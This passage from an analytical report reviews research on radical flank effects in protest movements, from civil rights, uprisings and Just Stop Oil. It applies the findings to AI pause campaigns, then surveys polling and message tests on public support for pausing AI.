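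Much of that increase may be momentary, since people who have just read about the environment are likely to think of it when asked about national problems. The rise in policy support is smaller but more interesting, because it contradicts the French result. One possible reason is that the British comparison group had read nothing. The articles may have helped by reminding people of the issue, in which case an equally prominent article about a peaceful march might have done as well or better. Vandeweerdt leans towards judging the activism beneficial overall, arguing that policy support matters more than whether people call themselves environmentalists. In a straw poll of twelve colleagues, six leaned the same way, one disagreed and five thought it too uncertain to say.

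The trial included no questions about any moderate group, so it offers no direct evidence of a radical flank effect in the strict sense. Its results suggest that coverage of blockades could make AI seem more important to people, and perhaps increase support for regulation, while making them less inclined to see themselves as part of the movement. Such coverage would be more useful to a campaign that lobbies legislators than to one that needs volunteers.

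### How the experiments favour contrast

Most of the experiments that found a gain for moderates made it unusually easy to tell the groups apart. Simpson and colleagues described each group separately, under its own name, and checked that participants had understood. Dasch and colleagues removed people who failed their reading checks. Members of the public form opinions of PauseAI, PauseAI US, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race without such checks, and these names are easy to mix up.

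Participants also read about the moderates within minutes of reading about the radicals, which makes them more likely to contrast the two groups and less likely to lump them together. Someone who sees a report about a blockade in March and hears from a PauseAI volunteer in June may remember only that AI protesters block doors. A simple test would be to vary the time between the two descriptions, as Simpson and colleagues recommended for future research.

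The experiments also artificially equalised attention by making sure that people read about peaceful protests as well as disruptive ones. Real news coverage is much less even. Waging Nonviolence (2022) makes this point in defence of radical tactics, noting that activists throwing soup at a Van Gogh painting drew almost 50 million views on Twitter alone. Experiments that measure the effect on each reader don't account for differences in how many people read about each protest.

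Reaching more readers increases support only if the average effect on them is positive. Suppose a march reaches 100,000 people and wins over 2% of them, while a blockade reaches two million and puts off 1%. The march gains 2,000 supporters and the blockade loses 20,000. The blockade's coverage could still be worth having if it made the issue more salient. However, it would do little for a moderate group's image unless the reports also mentioned that group, as the invented articles always did.

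The tactics in these experiments were often harsher than anything Stop AI usually does. A peaceful blockade might cause less assimilation than stone-throwing, but it would also contrast less with moderate groups' tactics, so the results do not show whether its net effect on those groups would be better or worse.

The experiments also did not include opponents who tried to persuade people that the groups were the same. The closest case is the Austrian moderates who endorsed the radicals, but they made the connection themselves. An AI company or a hostile politician could link PauseAI to Stop AI by pointing out that Stop AI's founders once worked alongside PauseAI, and PauseAI would have to respond while reporters were still covering the blockade.

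## Radical flanks in real movements: civil rights, uprisings and climate protest

Researchers who study real movements can't randomly assign people to live through a riot or a motorway blockade, so they have to estimate what would have happened without it. Some of their methods are much more convincing than others.

### Money for moderate civil rights groups

Herbert Haines introduced the term "radical flank effect" in a 1984 article on the funding of American civil rights organisations, and published a book about it four years later. According to Morgan's review of the book, Haines collected figures on the outside funding of seven organisations from 1952 to 1970, including money from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and the government. The National Urban League was the most moderate of the seven, followed by the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People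 (NAACP). Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference was more radical than both, and the Congress of Racial Equality and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee were the most radical.

The moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total income rose sharply in the 1960s. The two most radical groups generally received less after 1965. Haines concluded that white donors had reacted to radicalism by supporting moderates rather than abandoning the cause. Congress seemed to react similarly when it met moderate groups' long-standing demands with the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Both passed during a crisis in which many Black Americans appeared to be losing patience with gradual methods.

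The timing fits this explanation, but it fits others too. White sympathy was rising for reasons that may have had little to do with comparisons between moderate and radical groups. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) reports that the share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem jumped from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963. People who had just started to care about civil rights might well have donated to the best-known organisation, which was usually a moderate one. The federal government also began spending heavily on anti-poverty work in 1964, and a group like the Urban League was well placed to receive some of that money whatever the radicals did. Some donors may also have moved their money to moderate groups when the radical ones turned towards Black Power, in which case part of the moderates' gain would be money the radicals lost.

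It is also hard to say when the radical flank appeared, because radicalism is relative, as Haines stressed. White Americans had once thought the NAACP radical. King's organisation could count as the flank in 1957, but ten years later it looked moderate beside the Black Panthers. Changing the label over time is reasonable as history, but it makes the theory difficult to refute, because almost any year in the period had some group more radical than the rest.

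The figures are weak. Morgan points out that Haines had to estimate 46% of the outside income or leave it blank. The seven organisations also do not include the Black Muslims or the Black Panthers, whose growing appeal was supposed to have made moderates more acceptable.

Chenoweth and Schock criticise Haines for treating increased funding as evidence that radicals helped the movement overall, when funding is only a means to success. Funders can also change what a group does. *The Price of Civil Rights* attributes a substantial change in the NAACP's agenda earlier in the century to its biggest funder, the Garland Fund. Similarly, if Stop AI's blockades brought a moderate AI group new donors, those donors might want it to ask for less than a pause.

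A broader test did not support the theory. The sociologist William Gamson studied a random sample of 53 American groups that had challenged the authorities between 1800 and 1945. Chenoweth and Schock report that less militant groups in the sample were no more likely to succeed when a more militant group was pursuing the same interests. Gamson did find that groups that used violence often did well themselves.

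### Protests, headlines and votes in the 1960s

The political scientist Omar Wasow studied voting in the same period. He compared how American counties voted in the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972, depending on whether a Black-led protest had taken place within 100 miles during the previous two years. He followed each county over time, which removes the influence of anything about it that stayed the same, such as its region.

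In counties that were at least 90% white, exposure to non-violent protest raised the Democratic vote share by about 1.6 percentage points. Exposure to violent protest lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points, depending on the data and the statistical model. Wasow used the Democratic vote as a rough measure of white support for racial equality, because Democrats had become the party of civil rights and their opponents were appealing to white voters who disliked the movement.

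Violent protests may, however, have broken out mainly where white voters were already turning against the Democrats. To account for this, Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, when 137 violent protests followed King's assassination. Fewer people gather outside in the rain, so counties that stayed dry that week were more likely to be near a violent protest, for a reason unrelated to how they were going to vote.

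Some invented numbers show how the method works. Suppose 60% of dry counties were near a violent protest but only 40% of wet ones were, and the Democratic vote fell by one point more in the dry counties. If rain affected the vote only by preventing protests, the whole of that one-point gap must come from the extra 20% of counties that were exposed. The effect on an exposed county would then be

1 ÷ (0.6 − 0.4) = 5 percentage points.

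Wasow's actual estimates, for counties that were at least 90% white, were between 5.6 and 7.9 points. The method would fail if wet and dry counties differed in some other way that affected the election. Wasow checked for this using rainfall from early April, before the assassination, and from 11 to 30 April, when few protests took place. Neither was related to the vote in November. Only rain in the week when about 95% of the protests happened was related to it, as one would expect if the protests affected the vote.

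This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but the size of the effect is uncertain. More conventional comparisons of the same protests gave a loss of only 1.6 to 1.8 points. The larger figures apply only to places where the weather determined whether a protest happened, and those places may have been unusual. Weather systems also cover whole regions, so hundreds of neighbouring counties that had rain at the same time provide much less independent evidence than hundreds of unrelated counties would.

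Wasow also estimated what would have happened if King had lived and the 137 protests had not taken place. The Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of 10,000 simulated elections. The simulations used a cautious estimate of the protests' effect, a Democratic loss of about two points in exposed counties. But they also assumed that nothing else about the election would have changed, which is hard to believe if King had been alive to campaign.

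News coverage is a plausible link between the protests and the votes. Front-page headlines about civil rights tracked non-violent protest, and headlines about riots tracked violent protest. Public concern followed a similar pattern. By August 1967, about 41% of people named crime, riots or related issues as the country's most important problem.

Wasow argues that the authorities' response also affected press coverage. A peaceful protest could be a dull story if the police left it alone. If police or vigilantes attacked it, it got far more coverage, most of it still about rights. Civil rights leaders chose Birmingham and Selma partly because they expected the local police chiefs to lose their tempers. If both sides were violent, reporters focused on disorder.

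Wasow's non-violent category includes sit-ins and other illegal disruption, so it covers the kind of blockade that Stop AI organises. But the civil rights protesters got much of their sympathetic coverage because police treated them brutally, which doesn't happen in a routine arrest outside OpenAI's offices. The civil rights protesters were also asking for rights they had been denied, which gave viewers a direct reason to sympathise.

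Wasow cites other research on riots that reached different conclusions. Ryan Enos and colleagues found that violent protest in Los Angeles produced a liberal shift in votes on certain education measures, and Richard Fording found that Black political violence led to more welfare spending under specific conditions. These results need not contradict Wasow's, because the same riot could frighten officials into spending more on poor neighbourhoods and voters into electing someone who promised law and order. In an interview with Blei, Enos also warned against applying the 1968 result to the present, because racial tension was then close to its peak for the century and the riots were far more destructive than recent ones.

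### Armed groups beside peaceful uprisings

Chenoweth and Schock looked for a similar effect in 106 mainly non-violent campaigns against governments between 1900 and 2006, using the data behind Chenoweth and Stephan's book. They recorded whether each campaign had a violent flank and, if so, whether the armed group came from inside the movement or was a separate force in the same country.

| Violent flank | Campaigns | Succeeded |
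|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 35 (60%) |
| Armed group from within the movement | 29 | 12 (41%) |
| Separate armed group in the country | 19 | 10 (53%) |

Overall, 46% of campaigns with a violent flank succeeded, compared with 60% of those without one. With so few campaigns, this gap of about 14 points could be due to chance (P = 0.136). A rough 95% range runs from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 4, which is compatible with serious harm but not with much benefit. The gap was wider for armed groups that came from within the movement, but the evidence was still weak (P = 0.094), and the gap disappeared once Chenoweth and Schock controlled for other factors.

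The benefits and harms may have cancelled out, as the War Prevention Initiative concludes in a summary for activists, but a sample of 106 could also be too small to detect a real effect. Chenoweth and Schock call their results only suggestive.

They found a clearer relationship between violent flanks and turnout. Adjusted for the size of the country, campaigns with violent flanks had about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for campaigns without them. Since larger campaigns were more likely to win, violent flanks could reduce a movement's chances by discouraging people from joining. But low turnout could also come first, with activists taking up arms because too few people have joined the peaceful campaign.

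To address this problem, Chenoweth and Schock examined four campaigns in which the armed group either already existed or appeared when peaceful participation was at its height. They concluded that armed groups damaged the failed campaigns in Burma in 1988 and in South Africa from 1952 to 1961, and both helped and harmed the successful campaigns in the Philippines and in South Africa from 1983 to 1994. Four cases cannot establish an average effect, but they are evidence against the idea that low turnout always precedes the appearance of armed groups.

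*A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns* (Tompkins, 2015) used a later version of the data. It found that radical flanks made repression more likely and more severe, and that fewer people took part after the repression. But the campaigns did not necessarily make less progress overall. Presumably some governments made concessions even as they cracked down.

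Belgioioso, Costalli and Gleditsch (2019), in *Better the Devil You Know?*, suggest that a government has a reason to make a deal with a peaceful movement when it fears that a small terrorist group will grow into an insurgency, but only if the movement's leaders can keep their followers from joining the terrorists. This is easier for a movement with a single leadership and a clear chain of command.

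They tested this on 109 campaigns between 1946 and 2006, treating each year of a campaign as a separate record. They counted a year as having fringe terrorism if groups with the same broad goal as the campaign carried out at least three attacks. Fringe terrorism alone made little difference once they allowed for the campaign's structure, but combined with a centralised leadership it was strongly associated with substantial concessions. Neither riots nor a general measure of violent flanks showed this pattern.

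In Thailand, for example, bombs went off in early 2006 during a large and well-organised peaceful campaign against the prime minister, Thaksin Shinawatra. Thaksin called new elections that February, citing the danger that "ill-intentioned people" would turn the campaign violent. In Sri Lanka, by contrast, the moderate Tamil leadership was weak. The Tamil Tigers, originally one of several small militant groups, displaced it, and decades of civil war followed.

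The theory is sensible, but the estimated effect is suspiciously large. For a centralised campaign with a 20% chance of substantial concessions in a given year, the published coefficients imply that terrorism would raise the chance to about 83%. This result probably depends on a small number of campaigns. Belgioioso and colleagues do not recommend the tactic, and they warn that fringe violence drives away supporters and may prevent strong organisations from forming. They found no case in which a mainstream movement had organised the attacks or colluded in them.

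None of this would help a pause campaign much, because no government expects a civil war over AI and the pause groups have no common leadership that could promise to restrain anyone.

Chenoweth and Schock, Tompkins, and Belgioioso and colleagues all took their campaigns from the same data project, so their results are not independent. They disagree partly because Chenoweth and Schock counted only complete victory as success, while Belgioioso and colleagues also counted partial concessions such as negotiations or a change of policy. Violent flanks might sometimes help a movement win concessions without making complete victory more likely.

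### The week Just Stop Oil blocked the M25

Climate protest in Britain is a closer parallel to the AI groups, because the radicals were non-violent and the government was democratic. From 7 to 11 November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil climbed the gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, knew the dates in advance and commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 1,741 people on 4 November. YouGov surveyed 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November.

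Social Change Lab asked about Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental group. Average support for it rose from 4.35 to 4.41 over the fortnight, and identification with it rose from 3.98 to 4.06. Both rose more among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown more, by 0.14 for identification (p = 0.004) and 0.09 for support (p = 0.007) per extra point of awareness. (The report's summary swaps these two p-values.) This is what one would expect if the blockade had made Friends of the Earth look more reasonable.

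The effect was tiny, however. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by only 0.21 points, because 87% of people had already heard of the group. Even if the link between awareness and support were entirely causal, the rise in awareness would have increased average support for Friends of the Earth by about 0.02 points (0.21 × 0.09), roughly a third of the total increase of 0.06.

Campaigners tend to quote a more impressive number. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) presents a rise from 50.4% to 53.7% in support for Friends of the Earth, equivalent to about two million people, as evidence of a radical flank effect. The fund finances disruptive climate groups, so it has an interest in finding such an effect. The percentages come from a single question about Friends of the Earth's goals, and the rise reflects everything that changed during the fortnight, not just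 the effect of the blockade.

The United Nations climate conference COP27 also took place during this period, from 6 to 18 November, and Social Change Lab accepts that it could explain the overall rise in support for both Friends of the Earth and climate policies. The whole country was exposed to the same news, so there was no comparison group that had not heard about the blockade. In an experiment, such a group would have shown how much opinion changed anyway.

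Social Change Lab instead compared people whose awareness had grown by different amounts, but it had not assigned them to those groups at random, as an experiment would. Someone who followed the news closely during COP27 would have seen more about Just Stop Oil and might also have read something favourable about Friends of the Earth. Their awareness of the first and opinion of the second would then rise together even if the blockade had no effect on anyone's opinion of moderate groups. Interviewing the same people twice controls for differences that stay fixed, such as age and long-held political views, but not for differences in what they read that fortnight.

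Social Change Lab replies that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil did not become more supportive of climate policies. The trend was slightly negative, though it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). If general interest in the climate conference explained the result, support for policies should have risen along with awareness. This is a good argument, but it doesn't rule out a narrower interest in environmental groups, which could make someone notice both organisations without changing their view of policy.

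The survey may also have helped create the effect. Respondents answered questions about a radical group and a moderate one together, which invites the comparison that a contrast effect depends on. A fresh sample interviewed only after the blockade would have shown how much the first questionnaire influenced answers to the second.

There were some signs of polarisation. People who knew more about Just Stop Oil tended to support climate policies more if they identified strongly with Friends of the Earth, and less if they identified weakly with it. This pattern was clear when Social Change Lab compared people's overall levels of awareness, but not when it looked at changes over the fortnight (p = 0.14). People who already disliked environmentalists may simply have had more reason to remember Just Stop Oil.

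Earlier surveys by the same organisation give firmer evidence about policy. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK* reports three polls of about 2,000 people each, taken before, during and after blockades of oil depots in April 2022. Each poll used a new sample, so earlier questions could not affect later answers. In the last poll, only 18% supported the protests and 56% opposed them, but support for the protesters' goals had changed by only 0.04 standard deviations (95% range −0.03 to 0.10). Any backlash against the policy was therefore probably small, at least in the first three weeks. The share who said they were likely to take part in some form of climate activism rose from 8.7% to 11.3%, although this may have been chance (p = 0.09).

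### Just Stop Oil's three years

Two weeks is a short time to judge a campaign that lasted from 2022 to 2025. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) examined the whole campaign in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*. They distinguished four ways a protest could backfire: turning the public against the policy, turning the public against the movement, making government policy worse, or increasing repression. Davis and Finnerty disclose that they have both belonged to other climate groups that use civil disobedience.

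Just Stop Oil drew a lot of attention with small disruptive actions. In April 2023 it got more coverage than Extinction Rebellion, which held a march in London that month at least a hundred times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest. But much of Just Stop Oil's coverage was hostile, and it became less informative over time. In April 2022, 19 of the 27 Guardian articles that mentioned the group stated its demand clearly. By June 2023, only two of 34 did, even though the Guardian was one of the more sympathetic newspapers.

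Few people learned what Just Stop Oil wanted. In an online survey of 250 people in July 2023, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could say with reasonable accuracy that it opposed new oil and gas projects and was not demanding an immediate end to all oil use. The sample was not representative, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. The group's name may have added to the confusion, since it sounds like a demand to stop all oil use.

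Newspaper articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, following a surge in coverage of Just Stop Oil. Berglund and colleagues think this was unlikely to be pure coincidence, though they accept that a correlation cannot prove it. The Conservative government and the Labour opposition were arguing over new licences at the time, which would have produced many of those articles anyway. But the government brought Just Stop Oil into that dispute, and one minister called Labour the group's "political wing". When coverage of Just Stop Oil peaked, coverage of licences did not rise to match, because the articles focused on the protesters.

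In May 2023 more people supported a ban on new licences than opposed it. By July opponents were ahead, but by February 2025 supporters led again. Worry about climate change stayed high throughout. Most of the change in support came from people who had voted Conservative. Berglund and colleagues attribute it to the government's arguments about energy security after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, rather than to Just Stop Oil, because most people didn't know what the group was demanding. That seems right but incomplete, because the government also used the group as a symbol of its opponents, which could influence voters who didn't know its demand.

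The Labour government that followed adopted a ban on new licences, which Labour had proposed in opposition. Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it had won and would end its disruptive protests. Berglund and colleagues say it is impossible to know whether any party would have taken a different position without the protests. They conclude that the group did not turn the public or policymakers against Britain's policies for reaching net-zero greenhouse gas emissions.

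They are less sure about the climate movement as a whole. Only 16% of the public had a favourable view of Just Stop Oil, but the research did not measure whether this affected opinion of other groups.

The strongest argument that radical flanks do harm is that they provoke repression. The government used Just Stop Oil to justify new restrictions on protest, and the police then applied them mainly to Just Stop Oil. In July 2024 a court sentenced five of its members to between four and five years in prison. Before the group became known, 63% of people in a February 2022 poll already supported measures against tactics such as blocking roads. In a 2023 survey that asked about non-violent disruption without naming anyone, only 29% thought prison was the right punishment, but a majority approved of the long sentences Just Stop Oil's members received in 2024. An unpopular group can thus make people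 more willing to accept harsh punishments, and the police can still use laws against blocking roads on everyone else.

These findings fit poorly with a theory that Davis had proposed earlier. According to Waging Nonviolence, the theory holds that more attention to an issue can lead to more public support. Just Stop Oil attracted attention, and perhaps drew some of it to licences, but public support for its demand did not grow.

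### Results by tactic and by outcome

Experiments in other countries are less reassuring about non-violent disruption than the British surveys. The French experiment described earlier, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found that extreme tactics, including blockades, made people less supportive of climate policies and less willing to join the movement. The German blockade experiment found little change in support for the protesters' demands. Two smaller studies, of 178 psychology students in Australia and 511 people in Britain, tested a blockade combined with spray paint. According to Anthropocene, these tactics reduced support for the activists but not for the wider movement or its cause.

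The experiment may have found a loss where the surveys did not because the French participants read about the protests in a controlled setting, while the British public had weeks to forget them, argue about them or ignore them. The countries also differ, and French voters may have had their own reasons to be wary of the policies.

The table brings these results together with those from earlier movements.

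| Tactic | Effect on moderate groups | Support for the policy or cause | Attention | Participation and repression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent disruption | Tiny gain in the M25 surveys; none in the French or German experiments | Little change in Britain; a fall in France; a gain for civil rights in the 1960s | Large increase, but often about the protesters | Tougher British protest laws; mixed results on willingness to join |
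| Property damage | No gain in France | Larger losses in France as tactics became more extreme; no loss in the spray-paint studies | Rarely measured separately | Less willingness to join in France |
| Violence against people | Gains in several experiments; in uprisings, concessions mainly for centrally led campaigns | Votes moved against civil rights in 1968 | Large increase, but about disorder | Lower turnout and more repression in uprisings |

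Property damage is the hardest tactic to assess because researchers often combine it with something else. Wasow's category of violent protests covered events with at least 30 participants that caused injuries or damage. The climate radicals in Simpson and colleagues' study damaged property but also threw stones. The 1968 result is therefore not an estimate of what would happen if an activist sprayed paint on a data centre, and the spray-paint studies are not evidence that the public would tolerate a fire there.

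The experiments and the historical record seem to disagree about violence against people. Moderate groups gained in several of the experiments when a radical group hurt people, but real violence was followed by lost votes, lower turnout and repression. This may be partly because the two kinds of research measured different things. Participants rated a named moderate group, which they could easily contrast with the radicals. Voters in 1968 had to choose between parties, and the Democratic Party stood for civil rights in general. Humphrey, who had led the fight for the Civil Rights Act in the Senate, seems to have lost votes because of riots he had no part in. Real violence also provokes reactions from governments and frightened bystanders, which experiments don't include.

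Whether non-violent disruption appears to work depends more on which outcome is measured than on which country is studied. Just Stop Oil made itself very unpopular, probably helped to put oil and gas licences in the news, did no visible lasting damage to support for its policy, and gave the government a reason to restrict protest. A campaigner who cared only about drawing attention to the issue could call that a success, but one who needed permission for future marches might not. Moderate groups gained little, if anything, so helping them is a poor reason to block roads.

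Researchers at the University of Hamburg suggest that radical and moderate groups can both benefit if they stress the same grievance, because the radicals attract attention that the moderates can then use. This is compatible with the Austrian finding that moderates do better when they distance themselves from radicals, provided that they reject the radicals' tactics but repeat their demand. The public also has to hear the demand, which is where Just Stop Oil struggled most. The name "Pause AI" is at least a more accurate description of the group's demand than "Just Stop Oil" was.

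Social Change Lab suggested that the April 2022 protests had little effect on climate concern partly because it was already so high, and that campaigns on less familiar issues might have more room to raise concern. An AI pause is probably less familiar, so a blockade outside an AI laboratory could raise concern more than the blockades of oil depots did. By the same reasoning, it could also put more people off.

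## What surveys and message tests say about widening support for an AI pause

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, yet the largest pause marches have drawn only hundreds of people. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund, Social Change Lab called this a "mobilization gap" and said almost nobody had studied how to close it. Two recent studies have compared messages about different AI harms, and messages about human extinction came last in both. Some advocates conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs, children or data centres instead. That may well bring in more people, but it is less clear that they would then support a pause.

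### Support for a slowdown and support for a halt

The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, while about a quarter thought the pace was about right. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% gave the "too quickly" answer in a February survey, almost the same share. Another 2% said "too slowly", 19% said "at about the right pace" and 16% were not sure. The share was lower in a September poll described in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), in which half of voters said that AI was moving too fast.

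People who want AI to slow down do not necessarily want it to stop. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a March Ipsos survey in which 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needed to slow down and 76% felt people needed to keep up with it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but that the public wants to slow development, not stop it. British opinion seems similar. Diffusion's *UK Compass*, based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults, found overwhelming support for more active regulation, but Diffusion's summary of the research, *UK AI Compass*, says the public "isn't asking anyone to stop".

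When polls describe a halt directly, support depends on the alternative they offer. In September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, says the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. It would also direct the government to seek international agreements. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% of respondents supported the pause and ban, including 63% of Republicans.

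The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found a much less favourable result. Its June survey had 1,007 likely voters choose between pairs of policies. Given a choice between a ban on more powerful systems and a law requiring companies to take specific safety and security measures, only 21% chose the ban (AI Policy Institute, *The AI Safety Majority*).

| What voters considered | Result | Poll |
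|---|---|---|
| A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose | Data for Progress, reported by Common Dreams |
| A ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards | AI Policy Institute |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation | AI Policy Institute |

These results are compatible because many voters would accept a halt if they thought the alternative was leaving companies alone, but would prefer safety standards. A government that wanted to avoid a pause could therefore take away much of the support for one by offering credible rules.

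However, people may dislike a pause less than the contrast suggests. The pause in Sanders's bill would end once the regulator had written its rules, so it is partly a way of getting standards. Someone who preferred standards to a ban might still agree that companies should stop until the standards exist, but neither poll offered that choice.

The international part of the demand is more divisive. Fox News (2026) asked voters in May whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently, and they split 51% to 49%. Six in ten Democrats preferred coordination, while six in ten Republicans preferred acting independently. A worldwide pause needs a lot of coordination, so Republicans who say AI is moving too fast may still oppose the treaty PauseAI wants.

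Support for a pause also matters less if few people base their vote on it. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports that in a July 2026 poll, 28% of voters named threats to democracy as their top issue, 27% the economy, 16% immigration and 13% healthcare. That leaves at most about 16% for all other issues, including AI. Politicians have had little reason to commit themselves. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) describes how possible presidential candidates avoided taking a position on Sanders's proposal in August.

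Many more people agree with a worry about AI when asked than think of it unprompted. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes an earlier American survey in which 59% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But in Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), only an estimated 9% of adults mentioned AI when asked to list the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next century, while 58% mentioned climate change and 42% mentioned nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. The difference in countries may explain a little of the gap.

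Those two surveys are old by the standards of this debate. By September 2026, about eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and the two goals were similarly popular in both parties. "Human control" could mean anything from a doctor checking a diagnosis to preventing an AI takeover, so the poll doesn't measure belief in extinction risk. But it suggests that a campaign about losing control of AI would no longer face an indifferent public.

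### Who is worried, and who started the movement

Public concern about AI is strongest in groups that differ a good deal from the technical circles where the movement began.

Women are more worried about AI than men in every survey here that compares them. In an online survey of 6,594 people by Blue Rose Research (2026), 40% of women were optimistic about the future development of AI and 43% were pessimistic, compared with 48% and 39% of men. A January 2026 Fox News poll also found that women were more likely than men to say the use of AI was moving too fast. A campaign that recruited men and women in proportion to their concern would soon have more women than men.

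Concern about AI also seems to be higher among people on lower incomes. The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to raise public concern about AI, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that women and people on lower incomes were substantially more concerned than average about AI's negative effects. The paper suggests that richer people trust institutions more and see AI as part of a system that works for them. The only evidence for this explanation is that the two attitudes occur in similar groups.

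In Blue Rose's survey, Black, Asian and Hispanic respondents were more optimistic than pessimistic about AI (by 47% to 33%, 48% to 36% and 46% to 36% respectively), while white respondents without a college degree were narrowly pessimistic (by 43% to 41%). The January Fox News poll likewise found white voters more likely than others to think AI was moving too fast. A pause campaign in the United States may therefore find it easier to recruit women and working-class white people than people from ethnic minorities, at least if it relies on existing worries about AI.

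Polls conflict on whether older or younger Americans are more concerned about the pace of AI. In the January Fox News poll, voters over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to say AI was moving too fast. In a late May survey by YouGov (2026), 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults. But Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story on the September poll, reports more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. Young people may have become more worried over the summer, or the difference may come from question wording and small subgroups. Generation Z was already the most pessimistic about jobs in March, when Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs.

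Party differences may be growing. In YouGov's survey, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By September, AP-NORC's figures were 76% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans. President Trump had publicly opposed a slowdown, which could have changed Republicans' minds, but the two pollsters asked different questions, so their results can't establish a trend. Neither party yet has a clear lead in public trust on the issue. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

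### Testing which harms make people act

Social Change Lab ran a preregistered, randomised trial with 3,467 British adults to find out which argument would get a worried person to act, something polls cannot show. In the trial, which it reported in March 2026, people read about a harm from AI and then answered questions about their willingness to act. On an index of the results from 0 to 100, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

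A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative to the most effective harm. It ranks the harms and shows roughly how far apart they are, but it does not show how many people each one moved. Suppose that zero means no more willingness to act than among people who read about no harm, and that reading about environmental harms raises the share who would sign a petition from 20% to 30%. Extinction's score of 14 would then correspond to a rise from 20% to 21.4%, a small effect that would still mean 14,000 extra signatures if the message reached a million people. If environmental harms had only a tiny effect, extinction would still score 14, but its effect would be negligible.

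More than a quarter of the participants, at least 867 people, signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. This usefully supplements the questions about intentions, because people often promise more than they do. But signing a petition during a survey takes only seconds, and the overall share does not show how many would have signed without reading anything.

A comparison between two harms uses only some of the British trial's 3,467 participants, so it is less precise than a result from the whole sample. Social Change Lab planned eight groups in each country in its funding proposal. If the British trial kept to that plan, each group had about 430 people, and the difference in signing rates between two groups would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The trial could distinguish a very effective message from a weak one, but it could easily rank two similarly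 effective messages in the wrong order.

Environmental harms may have done well because they are easier to act on than the others. Residents can ask a planning committee to refuse a proposed data centre, but they have no similar way to block unemployment or extinction. Britain also has a large environmental movement, so a message about water and electricity gives people who already care about climate change a new example of a familiar problem. If this existing concern is the main reason, the result reflects the size of the environmental movement's audience more than how frightening people find different AI risks.

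Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. This technique, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating every message highly.

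Messages about jobs did best, with messages about children a close second. The three messages about children did about equally well, so the theme's success did not depend on the wording of any one message. Existential risk came last overall. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's summary describes it as the weakest theme in every group.

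The method only ranks the 18 messages against each other, so it can't show whether all, some or none of them made people more willing to act. There was no control group that read no message, and participants judged which messages were compelling instead of being given something to do. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One mental health message, in which a speaker describes AI as a good therapist that made them doubt reality, did so badly that it pulled down its theme's average. A badly written message about extinction could have lowered the extinction theme's average in the same way.

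In the paper's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs, the winning theme, but they rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So even the most compelling message on a list can fail to give people anything to demand. The focus group findings fit Social Change Lab's result, where job loss scored well below environmental harms.

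Both organisations have a stake in the subject. Social Change Lab raises money to advise AI campaigns on mobilisation. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, another author works for the campaign agency Blue State, and their paper recommends the approach it tests. These interests do not make the results wrong, and Social Change Lab's preregistration limited its freedom to choose a convenient analysis. But they are a good reason to give the rankings more weight than the strategic advice based on them.

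### Why extinction might be a weak message

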